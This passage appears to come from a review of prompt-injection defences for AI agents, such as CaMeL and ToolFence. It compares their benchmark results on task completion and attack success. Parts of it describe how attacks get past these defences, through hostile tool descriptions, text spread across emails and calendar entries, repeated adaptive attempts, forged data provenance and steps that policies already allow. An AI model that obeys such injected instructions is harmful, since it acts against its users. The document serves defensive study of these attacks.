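Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL's policies also block the most tasks in Slack and Banking. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from calls that a real assistant would ask the user to approve, but that AgentDojo counts as failures. Better models won't remove that part of the loss, because the policies block calls with an untrusted recipient no matter which model wrote the program.

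Other re-runs gave results in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Li, Cao and Xiao compared CaMeL with their own system, ToolFence. With Qwen3-max, CaMeL completed 43.1% of AgentDojo tasks without attacks, compared with 66.3% for an undefended agent and 64.3% for ToolFence. With Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 37.1%, 59.8% and 57.5%. No attack succeeded against either defence. CaMeL averaged 81.7 seconds per run, about 13 times as long as an undefended agent, which they attribute to repeated rounds of writing and running code. They say they kept each rival's core mechanism and original settings where possible, which is a looser standard than Ma and colleagues' use of the published code and policies.

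In *SecureClaw*, the adapted run completed 29 of 97 tasks without attacks and 31.0% of cases under attack. The rival design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 of the 97 tasks without attacks and 56.6% of cases under attack.

### Zero attacks and zero tasks

CaMeL's worst result is on AgentDyn. Li, Wen and colleagues built this benchmark because they found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks require this, and each contains at least one instruction from an outside source that the agent has to follow, such as a request to log in before checkout. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent has more tools.

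| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% | 3.3% | 11.7% |

The percentages are the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks. CaMeL also let no attacks succeed, but that means little for an agent that gets nothing done. Li, Wen and colleagues blame the unfinished tasks on CaMeL's fixed program, which can't cover steps that only become apparent later. Progent's problem was that its rule-writing model had to assign permissions over a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until the rules blocked almost everything useful.

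The test was only partly faithful to CaMeL. Li, Wen and colleagues used the official code, but told every agent to finish its tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask. CaMeL is supposed to ask the user when a policy blocks a call. It also needs policies written for each set of tools, which Ma and colleagues gave as their reason for not running it on AgentDyn. The four models are also old. A newer planner with suitable policies and a user to consult would presumably score above zero, but a benchmark made entirely of tasks that need replanning will always be a poor fit for CaMeL. The designer of DRIFT, which did best of the three, is also AgentDyn's first author.

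ROPE's results suggest that data tracking isn't what makes these tasks impossible. ROPE keeps the ordinary agent loop and blocks a call when a sensitive argument came from untrusted content. In Ma and colleagues' run of AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% undefended, and the revised attacks succeeded against ROPE 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell more, from 36.7% to 25.0%. ROPE's designers ran this test themselves, so somebody else needs to repeat it.

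### Training the model instead

Given these drawbacks, a developer might prefer a model that ignores injections by itself. Such a model needs no labels or policies, can replan freely and doesn't interrupt the user. In AgentDyn, the defence that best balanced task completion and security was Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to follow the user's request over instructions in the data. It completed 55.0% of tasks, compared with 10.0% for the original Llama model, and attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time. Li, Wen and colleagues concluded that training may be the more practical approach.

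General-purpose models have also become better at resisting these attacks. Without any defence, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, allowed only 1.8% of Ma and colleagues' revised attacks. Adding CaMeL lowered that to 0.5% but reduced the share of tasks completed by 30 percentage points. Few companies would accept that trade on these numbers alone. GPT-5.5 allowed no attacks on MultiAgentDojo, which leaves even less reason to accept it.

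Training a model to resist prompt injection can make it complete fewer tasks. In Li, Cao and Xiao's tests on Llama 3.3 70B, two earlier training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, lowered the share of completed AgentDojo tasks from 59.8% to 50.2% and 48.1% respectively. A more serious objection is that a low attack success rate may only reflect a weak attack. Meta SecAlign, the most promising defence in AgentDyn, is also one of the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke, and Narisetty and colleagues give the success rate of that attack as 96%. AgentDyn used a fixed attack, which its designers acknowledge is weak against the latest models.

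Attackers can also try more than once. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that newer ones have since replaced, against an adaptive attacker in coding environments:

| Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63.0% |

The failure rate rises with repeated attempts, though a little less sharply than they suggest when they read it as climbing towards certainty. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate after a hundred attempts was 63.0%, which suggests that some targets were much harder than others and held out throughout. For a company whose agent reads public email, 63% is still more relevant than 4.7%, because an attacker can easily make a hundred attempts.

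An attack's success rate also depends on the test setting. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, found that the same text succeeded against a coding agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in either 2.2% or 97.8% of trials, depending on where in its work the agent encountered it.

### The limits of a guarantee

Repeated attempts don't weaken a rule written in ordinary code. If CaMeL's policy refuses to send email to an untrusted address, the hundredth attempt fails for the same reason as the first. But this holds only for the data and actions that the labels and policies cover. Li, Cao and Xiao's results on three other benchmarks show what can happen outside that coverage. The figures are attack success rates with Qwen3-max.

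| Benchmark | Where the attacker's text is | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASB | Tool results and the agent's stored memory | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of the tools | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Several records met during a long task | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

The MCPTox result is probably explained by how CaMeL's planner handles tool descriptions. It reads them before it writes its program and treats them as trusted, so a hostile description reaches the one model that the design is meant to shield. ToolFence guards against this with an operator-approved list of tools. The AgentLAB attacks spread their text over search results, emails and calendar entries until the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. CaMeL's published policies were written for AgentDojo's tools, so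 its results on the other benchmarks also depend on how Li, Cao and Xiao adapted it.

These harder benchmarks show that tracking values is worthwhile, which AgentDojo can hardly show. When Li, Cao and Xiao removed ToolFence's checks on where arguments came from, attack success on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, and the agent completed almost the same share of tasks.

In a separate test of 285 unauthorised calls, ToolFence allowed five, all from a single task. The user's request in that task gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The number came from the user, so checking its origin did not reveal the attack.

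None of these re-runs tested CaMeL with attacks adapted to its design. Narisetty and colleagues say a proper adaptive test would include forging the source of a piece of data, persuading the user to approve an exception, leaking secrets through side channels, and reaching the attacker's goal through steps the policy already allows. Branch steering is an attack of the last kind and usually succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA, but CaMeL-NOVA ran without policies.
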